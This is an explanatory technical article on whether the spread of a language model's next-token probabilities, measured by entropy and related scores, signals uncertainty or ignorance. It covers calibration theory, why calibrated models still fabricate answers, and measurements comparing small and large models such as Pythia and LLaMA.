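# Token-probability spread as a signal of uncertainty in small and large language models

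## Next-token probabilities and how their spread is measured

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models, which write by choosing one piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Researchers call the probability distribution sharp, or peaked, when nearly all the probability falls on one piece, and flat when many pieces share it. Spread means how flat the distribution is.

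Many researchers treat the spread of next-token probabilities as a measure of a model's uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a peaked distribution typically indicates lower uncertainty about the next step and a flatter one higher uncertainty. The idea is attractive because models often give false answers fluently and confidently, and anyone who runs a model already has access to its probabilities. Some also believe that small models have flatter distributions than large ones when a question lies beyond what they learned. Testing either idea requires care in defining what is measured.

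### From scores to probabilities

Models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. If u(w) is the logit of token w, its probability is

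p(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the gaps between logits matter: adding 5 to all of them changes nothing, while a lead of 1 over a rival makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as that rival.

Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an example with a vocabulary reduced to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

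Temperature, written τ, is a setting that reshapes the distribution. The program divides every logit by τ before applying the softmax:

p(w) = exp(u(w)/τ) / Σ exp(u(v)/τ).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 100, each of the four words has a probability of 0.25. People lower the temperature when generating text because a full vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are individually improbable but together would appear often enough to spoil the writing. Temperature changes the spread without changing the words' ranking or what the network has learned, so a figure for spread means little unless the experimenter also reports the temperature.

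### Measures of spread

Token entropy is the standard measure:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

again summing over the vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2 the answer comes out in bits. (Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when N tokens have equal shares. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the ceiling is 15.6 bits.

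Suppose a user asks where a minor painter was born, and the model gives probability to only four town names. If each town has 0.25, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the sum, and the entropy is 2 bits. If one town has 0.94 and the other three have 0.02 each, the likeliest town contributes 0.084 and each of the others 0.113, so the entropy is about 0.42 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is 4 in the first case and 1.34 in the second.

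Two simpler measures are also used. Top-token probability is the largest p(w). The gap between the top two is the largest probability minus the second largest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) list it as Best-versus-Second-Best in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Four distributions over the same four towns show where the measures diverge.

| Probabilities of the four towns | Entropy (bits) | Top-token probability | Gap between top two |
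|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16 | 1.79 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Top-token probability doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided, so a tie between two towns scores the same as one leading town with three less likely ones. The gap between the top two probabilities leaves out all lower-ranked tokens, so a two-way tie scores the same as a four-way tie. Entropy distinguishes all four cases, but it is sensitive to the long tail of improbable tokens. If the remaining 0.06 in the last row were spread over a thousand tokens instead of three, the entropy would more than double, to 0.93 bits, even though the top token's probability would still be 0.94.

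Not every experimenter has the probabilities of the less likely tokens. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), an early study of false statements by OpenAI's GPT-3, computed entropy over only the five most probable tokens, which limits it to 2.32 bits. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Entropies from different papers are often not on the same scale, even when they share a name.

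Surprisal is −log₂ p(w), where w is the token that came next, so it doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among other tokens. In the sharp example above, the favoured town has a surprisal of 0.09 bits and each of the others 5.64 bits, although the distribution is the same. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) calls uncertainty "committal" when it depends only on the selected token's probability and "distributional" when it depends on the shape of the whole distribution. Entropy is the average surprisal of tokens drawn at random from the model's own probabilities.

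Averaging surprisal over text that people wrote gives the log loss, which developers minimise when they first train a model. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal, so a model that always faced four equally likely options would have a perplexity of 4. It measures how well a model predicts a text overall, but doesn't show which parts were hard to predict. It also depends on how the model cuts text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that cut text in the same way. One way to avoid this problem is to divide by the text's length in bytes, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) do in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* when they compare losses across model families. Token entropy has the same problem, because a name that is one token for one model may be three for another.

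An answer usually has many tokens, so an experimenter must reduce many values to one. Manakul and colleagues tried both the average and the maximum over a sentence, for surprisal and for entropy. The two can differ widely. In a ten-token sentence with one token at 5 bits and nine at 0.1 bits, the average is 0.59 bits and the maximum is 5 bits.

A token's position in the answer also matters. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) points out that token probabilities can mislead when an early token is wrong and everything after it is highly probable given that token. For example, if a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* began its answer with "Alfred", then "Russel" and "Wallace" would probably follow with very little entropy, and nearly all the uncertainty would appear at the first word.

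### Missing knowledge and free choice

A flat distribution can reflect either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a Swedish lake. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that spreads its probability there lacks a fact. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more training or a better model could remove it. The text "Vänern is" has many good continuations. Uncertainty there is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the text itself and would remain even in an infinitely large model with infinite training data.

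Entropy alone cannot tell the two apart. A model that split its probability evenly between "Sweden" and "Finland" after the longer text would have an entropy of 1 bit, and so would a model that split it evenly between "a" and "the" after the shorter one. Dentan and colleagues give a similar pair from a generated product description. After "$1," a model with high probabilities on both "699" and "499" is in real doubt about the price. After "$1,699 with", a choice between "an" and "the" affects only the wording. The formula for entropy contains probabilities and no meanings, so it treats a contradiction and a paraphrase alike. (Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread, is one attempt at a repair.)

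Entropy averaged over many texts is easier to interpret than entropy at a single token, provided the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that tokens it gives a 70% probability come next 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the mean entropy of a fully calibrated model is exactly the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but this result doesn't give the share of each at any one token. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without having learned any facts, for example if it ignored context and always predicted each token's overall frequency in the language.

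*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which studies models that predict numbers, attributes a model's inability to report its epistemic share to the training data. A model trained on one answer per question can estimate only its total uncertainty. Training on two independent answers per question, which ordinary text seldom supplies, would allow a separation, because the model could then predict the second answer given the first. In the lake example, a model uncertain of the country would shift sharply towards "Sweden" if the first answer were "Sweden", whereas one person's continuation of "Vänern is" would change its prediction of the next person's much less.

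Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either, depending on the class of model and the information it receives. Shorinwa and colleagues give tomorrow's temperature as an example of pure aleatoric uncertainty, but a model with this morning's pressure readings in its prompt could narrow the range, so part of that uncertainty would be missing information. Their example of epistemic uncertainty holds up better. When asked for the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini replied 6, but the digit is 5. Spread is most likely to indicate ignorance on questions with one short, checkable answer, because the aleatoric part should be small. Some of it remains even there, since a model can begin a correct answer with "It", "The" or the answer itself.

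### The claim and how to test it

Manakul and colleagues gave a clear early statement of the claim that a word drawn from a flat distribution is likely to be false. In their example, the footballer Lionel Messi may appear many times in a model's training text, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", the distribution may be flat. But there are thousands of John Smiths in many trades, so even a perfectly informed model would have a flat distribution there.

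The claim has three parts:

- Spread tracks ignorance, so that a model's distributions are flatter where it lacks the relevant fact.
- Small models show more spread than large ones on unfamiliar questions, meaning questions whose answers they did not learn in training.
- Spread can therefore flag fabrications.

A fabrication is a false answer presented as fact. Most researchers call it a hallucination, and many studies count any wrong answer as one. Jurafsky and Martin trace the problem to training that rewards predictable, coherent text but cannot ensure that the text is true.

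To detect wrong answers from spread, one computes a score for each answer and sets a threshold. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that replaces an answer with "I do not know" when its confidence falls below the threshold. The usual measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three wrong answers have entropies of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.4 bits and three right ones have 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in seven of the nine possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.78. The other two pairings both involve the wrong answer at 0.4 bits, a fabrication with a sharp distribution.

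AUROC depends only on the ranking of answers, so evidence that small models have flatter distributions does not show that the flatness is useful for identifying errors. If a small model's entropy were exactly 1 bit higher than a large model's on every answer, right or wrong, its distributions would be flatter, as the claim predicts, but its entropy would be no better at picking out its errors.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on instructions and questions paired with suitable responses. Most chatbots then go through another round of training that rewards the responses people prefer. This later training can change the token probabilities, so results for base models may not hold for the chat models most people use.

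"Small" is a relative label. Researchers measure a model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The small models in this literature mostly have between about 0.3 billion and 8 billion. Ahdritz and colleagues treat the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA as small because they pair it with larger versions, up to 65 billion, which serve as a stand-in for the truth. Shorinwa and colleagues call the 8-billion version of Llama 3 small and the 70-billion version large. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues study models ranging from under 10 million parameters to 671 billion, many of them far smaller than 7 billion.

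## Why theory expects a weaker model to spread its probabilities more

A smaller model usually ends training with a higher log loss than a larger one. If both models are calibrated, each model's average entropy equals its log loss, so the smaller model must also have higher average entropy, meaning its distributions are flatter on average. It is harder to explain why training should make the models calibrated.

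### From log loss to entropy

In a given context, let p(w) be the true probability that a person would continue with token w, and let q(w) be the model's probability. The model's log loss in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ p(w) log₂ q(w) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) + Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which is the same for every model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. Suppose people continue a sentence with "a" and "the" equally often, while a model gives "a" 0.8 and "the" 0.2. The text has an entropy of 1 bit and the model's log loss is 1.32 bits, so the divergence is 0.32 bits. When two models are tested on the same text, their log losses differ only because their divergences differ.

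Log loss still differs from spread. The model in the example has an entropy of only 0.72 bits, well below its log loss, because it is overconfident. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed comparing entropy with log loss to test calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model entropy calibrated when its average entropy over the text it generates equals its log loss on text written by people.

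Calibration produces this equality for a single token. When a calibrated model gives one token 0.7 and another 0.3, the first token comes next 70% of the time, so the average surprisal is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits, which is also the entropy of a 0.7/0.3 split. The same holds for every other distribution the model produces, so the overall averages agree too. Two calibrated models therefore differ in average entropy on the same text by the same amount as they differ in divergence.

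A lower loss doesn't guarantee a narrower spread unless the model is also calibrated. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) found that log loss falls predictably as models grow. But when the paper split log loss into three components, the one labelled confidence followed no consistent pattern.

The equality between entropy and log loss is most dependable for answers of a few tokens. During training a model reads only human text, but when it writes, it reads its own output, so small errors accumulate over a long answer. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, while the effective number of options at each step rose to 61.2 as it continued its own text. According to Cao and colleagues, the gap between entropy and log loss can, in the worst case, grow with the square root of the number of tokens written.

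### A worked example with birth months

Suppose we ask two models for the birth months of many people, whose births are spread evenly across the year. The larger model has learned the month for 80% of them and the smaller model for 20%, all of whom are among the 80%. When a model has learned a person's birth month, it gives that month a probability of 1. Otherwise it gives each month a probability of 1/12, for an entropy of log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits.

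| People | Share | Smaller model's entropy (bits) | Larger model's entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models know the month | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the larger model knows it | 60% | 3.58 | 0 |
| Neither model knows it | 20% | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Everyone, on average | 100% | 2.87 | 0.72 |

The log losses are also 2.87 and 0.72 bits, since a known month has a surprisal of 0 bits and an unknown one has a surprisal of 3.58 bits, whichever month is correct. Both models are calibrated, and the smaller model's average entropy is four times the larger one's.

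But the two distributions are identical for a person neither model has information about. The smaller model's distribution is flatter on average only because that model lacks the answer more often. The choice of questions can therefore create or remove the gap. The larger model averages 0.90 bits against the smaller model's 3.58 on questions the smaller model cannot answer, but there is no gap on questions the larger model cannot answer.

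Partial knowledge can produce a gap even on unfamiliar questions. Suppose the larger model has learned that a certain poet was born in summer, but not in which month. It divides its probability evenly among three months and has an entropy of 1.58 bits, 2 bits less than the smaller model. If such clues are right only 90% of the time, a calibrated model assigns a total probability of 0.1 to the other nine months, and its entropy rises to 2.21 bits. That is still clearly lower than the smaller model's entropy, even though the larger model doesn't know the answer either. The size of the gap on unfamiliar questions therefore depends on how much related information the larger model has, which the log-loss argument doesn't determine.

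Extra knowledge can also make a distribution flatter. If 80% of women named June were born in June, a small model that has learned only this pattern gives that month a probability of 0.8 and, with the rest spread evenly over the other months, has an entropy of 1.41 bits. A larger model may also have learned that a particular June was named after her grandmother, so it disregards the pattern and spreads its probability evenly over all twelve months, which gives 3.58 bits. Both models can be calibrated. More information lowers entropy on average but can raise it on a single question, so the theory allows a small model to have the sharper distribution in particular cases.

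### Why training should produce calibration

A small model could also answer every unfamiliar question with unwarranted confidence, but training on log loss penalises this heavily. Suppose the model gave January a probability of 0.9 for everyone whose birth month it didn't know, and divided the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other months. Its entropy on those people would be only 0.81 bits, but its log loss would be 6.23 bits, compared with 3.58 for an even guess, because eleven times out of twelve it would have given the true month a probability below 0.01.

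The usual reason to expect calibration is that log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting model errors, argues that minimising log loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the training data, so a model's probabilities should come to reflect the frequencies found there. But no real model reaches that minimum, and a small model ends further from it than a large one. If calibration depended on being close to the true distribution, small models would be the least calibrated, and the argument would fail for the models it is meant to describe.

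Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that the worry is legitimate. Their counterexample uses logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome with an S-shaped curve. The "no" cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the "yes" cases between −1 and 3. The correct probability of "yes" is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1, but an S-shaped curve cannot follow those steps. The curve with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated, even though logistic regression can also produce a flat line at 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated.

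Their solution is to require only that no relabelling of the model's outputs would lower the loss, which is weaker than requiring the best possible model. For example, if events to which a model gives 70% happen only 60% of the time, replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 would lower the loss. No relabelling would help exactly when every output matches the frequency of the events it is assigned to, which is what perfect calibration means. A model can satisfy this local form of optimality while lacking most of the facts in the world.

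Logistic regression fails because it cannot carry out the relabelling. A deep network can do so with a few extra layers, and Błasiok and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to miss such an easy improvement. They add that the relevant loss is the one on new data. Earlier image classifiers were often miscalibrated because developers trained them to fit small datasets exactly, so low loss on the training images didn't mean low loss on others. Language models train on so much text that their losses on training text and new text are nearly the same.

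Temperature gives a simple version of the argument that applies directly to entropy. Raise each of a model's probabilities to the power 1 + α and rescale them to add up to 1, which is the same as setting the temperature to 1/(1 + α). At α = 0, the rate at which log loss changes with α is

log loss − entropy.

Sharpening or flattening a model's distribution can lower its log loss unless its entropy already equals that loss. Sharpening helps when entropy is greater than the loss, and flattening helps when it is smaller. A network can do either by scaling its logits, so ordinary training should find the best scale. Braverman and colleagues proved the corresponding result for whole texts. Raising the probability of every text to the single power that minimises log loss makes the model's entropy over its own text equal its log loss on human text. This calculation is impractical for long texts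 because it requires adding up probabilities over every possible text.

### From tokens to answers

Calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated answers, because the same answer can begin with different tokens, as in "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) extended the argument from tokens to meanings. They group a model's possible answers by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. The probability of the most likely meaning is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often its most likely meaning is right. For example, that meaning should be right on 70% of the questions where semantic confidence is 70%.

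Suppose instead that the model is right on only 60% of them. It could then lower its log loss by an average of 0.03 bits per question of that kind. To do so, it would multiply the probability of every answer with the favoured meaning by about 0.64 and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, which turns 70% into 60%.

Formally, let x be a question, z a possible answer, k* the most likely meaning and c its probability. The model is calibrated if, for every value of c,

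Pr(the correct meaning is k*, given c) = c.

Now let τ be any function that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1, and define an adjusted model by

p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) × exp(τ(c)) if z means k*, and p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) otherwise.

The theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no choice of τ lowers its expected log loss. This equivalence holds for any way of grouping answers and contains no term for the model's size or accuracy.

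To conclude from the theorem that real models are calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement, which they find plausible but haven't proved. A model generates one token at a time, so to lower the probability of every "Paris" answer, it must adjust its first-token probabilities according to how likely each token is to lead to "Paris". This adjustment is easy only if the network can already estimate its own distribution over answers from the question, though it doesn't have to identify the correct answer.

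That condition suggests when calibration should fail. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought, it often cannot predict the answer it will reach. Training that rewards preferred or correct responses is another risk, because it no longer minimises log loss, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### What happened when the theory was tested

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five example questions with answers in the style the researchers wanted: a short phrase, a full sentence or a chain of thought.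 For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration didn't depend significantly on size, and models with 1 billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated. More accurate models didn't have lower calibration error either. Some earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probability of a single answer letter.

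A calibrated model's average confidence equals its average accuracy. A small calibrated model that answers 20% of trivia questions correctly must therefore give its most likely answers an average probability of about 20%, while a large one that answers 70% correctly must average about 70%. So among base models answering directly, the less accurate ones should give answers that vary more from one sample to the next.

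However, the experiment measured only the leading answer. The other 80% could be divided among five answers or fifty, which would give very different entropies. The experiment also didn't test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every leading answer 20% and was right on 20% of questions would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for finding errors.

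The exceptions were largely the ones predicted. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The clearest comparison was between three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained further on example responses, still with log loss, were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour responses that people or other models preferred. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a small chat model to have flat probabilities, and instruction tuning often sharpens them, as a later section describes.

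Chain-of-thought instead made base models underconfident. On the school mathematics problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. A large spread on these problems was therefore a poor sign that the model didn't know the answer.

To test the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) to predict each model's distribution of answers directly from the question. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also better calibrated. Most of the poorly calibrated cases involved chain-of-thought, but one was the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences. Very small models may therefore sometimes fail the condition even without a chain of thought.

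### Why a calibrated model must make errors

In the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a calibrated base model must produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. In their opening example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told to answer only if it knew. It replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each reply looks definite, so a reader can see the uncertainty only by repeating the question or inspecting the probabilities.

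The argument connects writing true statements to recognising them. Take a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and use the language model as a judge: it labels a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false answers. If V is the number of valid answers, then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong labels) − V/E − δ.

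Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold with how often those statements occur in the training distribution. It should be small after pretraining because it is the rate at which log loss would change if the model scaled all those probabilities up or down together. If δ is not zero, the model could still lower its loss through this simple rescaling.

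If a person's birthday never appears in the training text and the model can't answer "I don't know", it must choose among 364 wrong dates and one right one. A calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so when the model is used to classify dates as true or false, it labels every date false. It mislabels the true half of the test set, for a misclassification rate of 0.5. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it guesses a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

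A second model might choose one date at random for each unknown person and give it a probability of 1. It would be wrong just as often as the first model, but its entropy would be zero instead of 8.5 bits. Its δ would be close to 1, and its log loss would be infinite because it would usually give the true date a probability of zero. Fabrications therefore show up as spread when a model is calibrated as well as ignorant. Log-loss training favours the first model over the second.

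Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts fall into this category from the share of training facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people mentioned only once, roughly 20% of further mentions would probably concern people who don't appear in the training data. A calibrated base model should therefore give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions, apart from some small corrections. *Innovation* (2026), which restates Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier version of the bound, notes that the result for a calibrated model depends on assumptions about how facts are distributed. Without one of these assumptions, the earlier bound no longer guarantees any false answers once the training set is large enough.

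This minimum doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has, because facts missing from the training text are unavailable to a larger model too. Size matters through another source of error that the paper describes, which is that a model can be too limited to represent a pattern in the data. Its example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, its error rate in choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" is at least 50%. If calibrated, it would have an entropy of 1 bit between those endings, while a model that uses the whole sentence could have almost none, even if both were trained on the same text.

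A model can have low entropy without knowing the answer if it has learned to say "I don't know". A model that always gave that reply would have zero entropy and make no false statements, although it would predict ordinary text very badly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models, and that a model which avoids it must be miscalibrated in the sense of δ. In a later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that models trained further to be reliable should be poorly calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects the claim that only larger models can avoid fabrication. A small chat model could thus have low entropy on an unfamiliar question because it has learned to decline, or because later training has made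 it overconfident. One has to read the answer to tell which.

### Questions unlike the training text

The theory predicts calibration on questions that resemble the training data, so it may not apply to all unfamiliar questions. It can still apply when only the answer is unfamiliar, as with an obscure person's birthday. The training data contains many birthdays, including many the model could not have predicted, and training has penalised the model for guessing them too confidently. When the type of question is unfamiliar, calibration is less assured. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to find miscalibration on TruthfulQA, for example, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The popular wrong answer may appear many times in the training data, so a model could give it a high probability.

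A model can also be well calibrated over a broad mixture of questions but poorly calibrated on particular kinds. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in all its answers and is right on 90% of questions about famous people and 50% of questions about obscure ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right 70% of the time and appears perfectly calibrated, although it is overconfident on the obscure people, where a warning would be useful. Log-loss training should correct this if the network can easily tell the two groups apart, because giving them different confidence levels would lower its loss. A network that doesn't recognise a name as obscure can't make this adjustment. The calibration theorem doesn't establish whether small models are worse at recognising obscurity, so this has to be tested experimentally.

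## Measured spread in base models of different sizes

On ordinary text, larger base models have sharper next-token distributions on average. Some of the best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models that were trained on the same text and differ almost only in size. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters on about 9 million tokens of Wikipedia. The average entropy across all positions fell steadily as model size increased.

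In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) found the same trend in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from OLMo 2, another open family. They tested each model on about two million tokens of its own training data. Mean entropy closely matched log loss at the end of training, as the calibration argument predicts, so the larger models had lower loss and lower entropy.

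*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that log loss fell from 2.35 nats (3.39 bits) for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to 2.12 nats (3.06 bits) for the 7-billion-parameter model. If entropy matched loss on that text, the effective number of options at each token fell only from about 10.5 to 8.3.

Matching averages could hide opposite errors if a model's predictions were too flat in some places and too sharp in others. *When Less is More* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, checked for this by sorting each text's tokens into ten groups by entropy and comparing each group's mean entropy with its mean surprisal. On human text, the slope relating the two was 0.971, where 1 would mean that they rise by equal amounts, so tokens with higher entropy were harder to predict by about the expected amount.

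The trend does not hold in every context. The 70-million-parameter Pythia had higher entropy than the 6.9-billion-parameter one in 90.2% of contexts, so the smaller model had equal or lower entropy in about one context in ten. Chang and colleagues explain the trend by comparing a small model to one that can use fewer of the preceding words, like the trigram model. Their explanation allows for exceptions because extra information lowers entropy on average but can raise it in a single context, as in the example of the women named June.

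### Extrapolating to an infinitely large model

Chang and colleagues used the falling curve to estimate how much of a model's entropy comes from the text itself. They assumed that an infinitely large model would have learned the true distribution, so any entropy it still had would be aleatoric. They call this limit the asymptotic entropy. For each context they describe the curve as

e(s) = z + b × (a₀.₅/x^0.5 + a₁/x + a₂/x² + … + a_K/x^K), with x = max(1, q(s − g)).

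Here s is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the other letters are non-negative constants for that context. As s grows, the fractions shrink towards zero and e(s) approaches z, the asymptotic entropy. Residual entropy is the excess over that limit, e(s) − z.

Suppose the limit z is 0.5 bits and entropy follows z + 3/x. Models at x = 1, 2 and 3 then have entropies of 3.5, 2 and 1.5 bits, and the largest has a residual entropy of 1 bit. At the start of a new sentence, the same models might have entropies of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5 bits. The limit there is probably close to 1.5 bits, so the largest model has almost no residual entropy, although its raw entropy is the same in both places.

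A separate curve can't be fitted reliably to each context, because each curve has 15 constants at the default K of 10, there are only seven model sizes, and the entropies are noisy. Chang and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the 70-million-parameter Pythia to predict the constants from the text, which pools information from similar contexts. The resulting entropy predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual entropies of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A much simpler curve, with K = 1, did equally well.

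They use residual entropy to forecast fabrication while a model is writing. Their example is a question about who wrote a film's screenplay. Few names can be right, so a flat distribution there suggests that the model is about to invent one. The remedy adjusts top-p sampling, a common method that draws only from the likeliest tokens, up to a total probability of p. Chang and colleagues set p to

exp(−residual entropy / T),

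with entropy in nats and T an adjustable constant. If T is 1 and the residual entropy is 1 bit (0.69 nats), the model has twice as many effective options as it should, and p is 0.5. If the residual entropy is zero, p is 1 and no token is excluded.

In automatic tests on continuations of factual and false prompts, this method produced more factual text than ordinary top-p sampling at the same level of diversity. It also did better than a version that lowered p whenever raw entropy was high, which is good evidence that free choice accounts for much of the raw entropy. Human judges rated the new method's text as more factual in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but their preference for the method's overall quality was.

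The gains were also small when Chang and colleagues used residual entropy to classify existing sentences as true or false. Across three datasets, adding residual entropy to a classifier that used only perplexity raised its average score from 0.444 to 0.454. Adding residual and asymptotic entropies to a classifier that already used the perplexities and entropies of both a small and a large Pythia model raised the average from 0.511 to 0.527. Those last two figures may be too high, because the researchers chose the inputs using the test scores.

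The method can miss a model's ignorance where fabrication is especially likely. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, models of every size may spread their probability over the calendar. The curve is then flat, the estimated limit is high and the residual entropy is close to zero, just as if any date were acceptable. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that even an infinitely large model might not reach the true distribution, because its training data would still be limited.

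### Running a small and a large model on the same text

Ahdritz and colleagues compared a small model directly with a large one. They ran both on Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training data ended, so that the large model couldn't have memorised them. They selected tokens where the small model was unsure, for example with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, and checked the large model's entropy at the same tokens. If it was close to zero (below about 0.2 bits), they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic, because the answer was evidently knowable. If it was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled the uncertainty "aleatoric-like".

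The hedge in that second label matters because the label covers facts that neither model has learned as well as free choices. The opposite error is also possible, since a large model that has memorised a passage will assign high probability to wording that was a free choice.

In a comparison of LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, the places where only the small model had high entropy tended to be dates, people's names and specific technical terms, as one would expect if the larger model had learned more facts. Elsewhere the small and large models' entropies were strongly correlated, and this held across model families and types of text. For instance, both tend to have high entropy after a full stop, where many different words can follow. High entropy in a small model is therefore often a poor sign that it lacks knowledge, because a much better model would also have high entropy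 at the same place.

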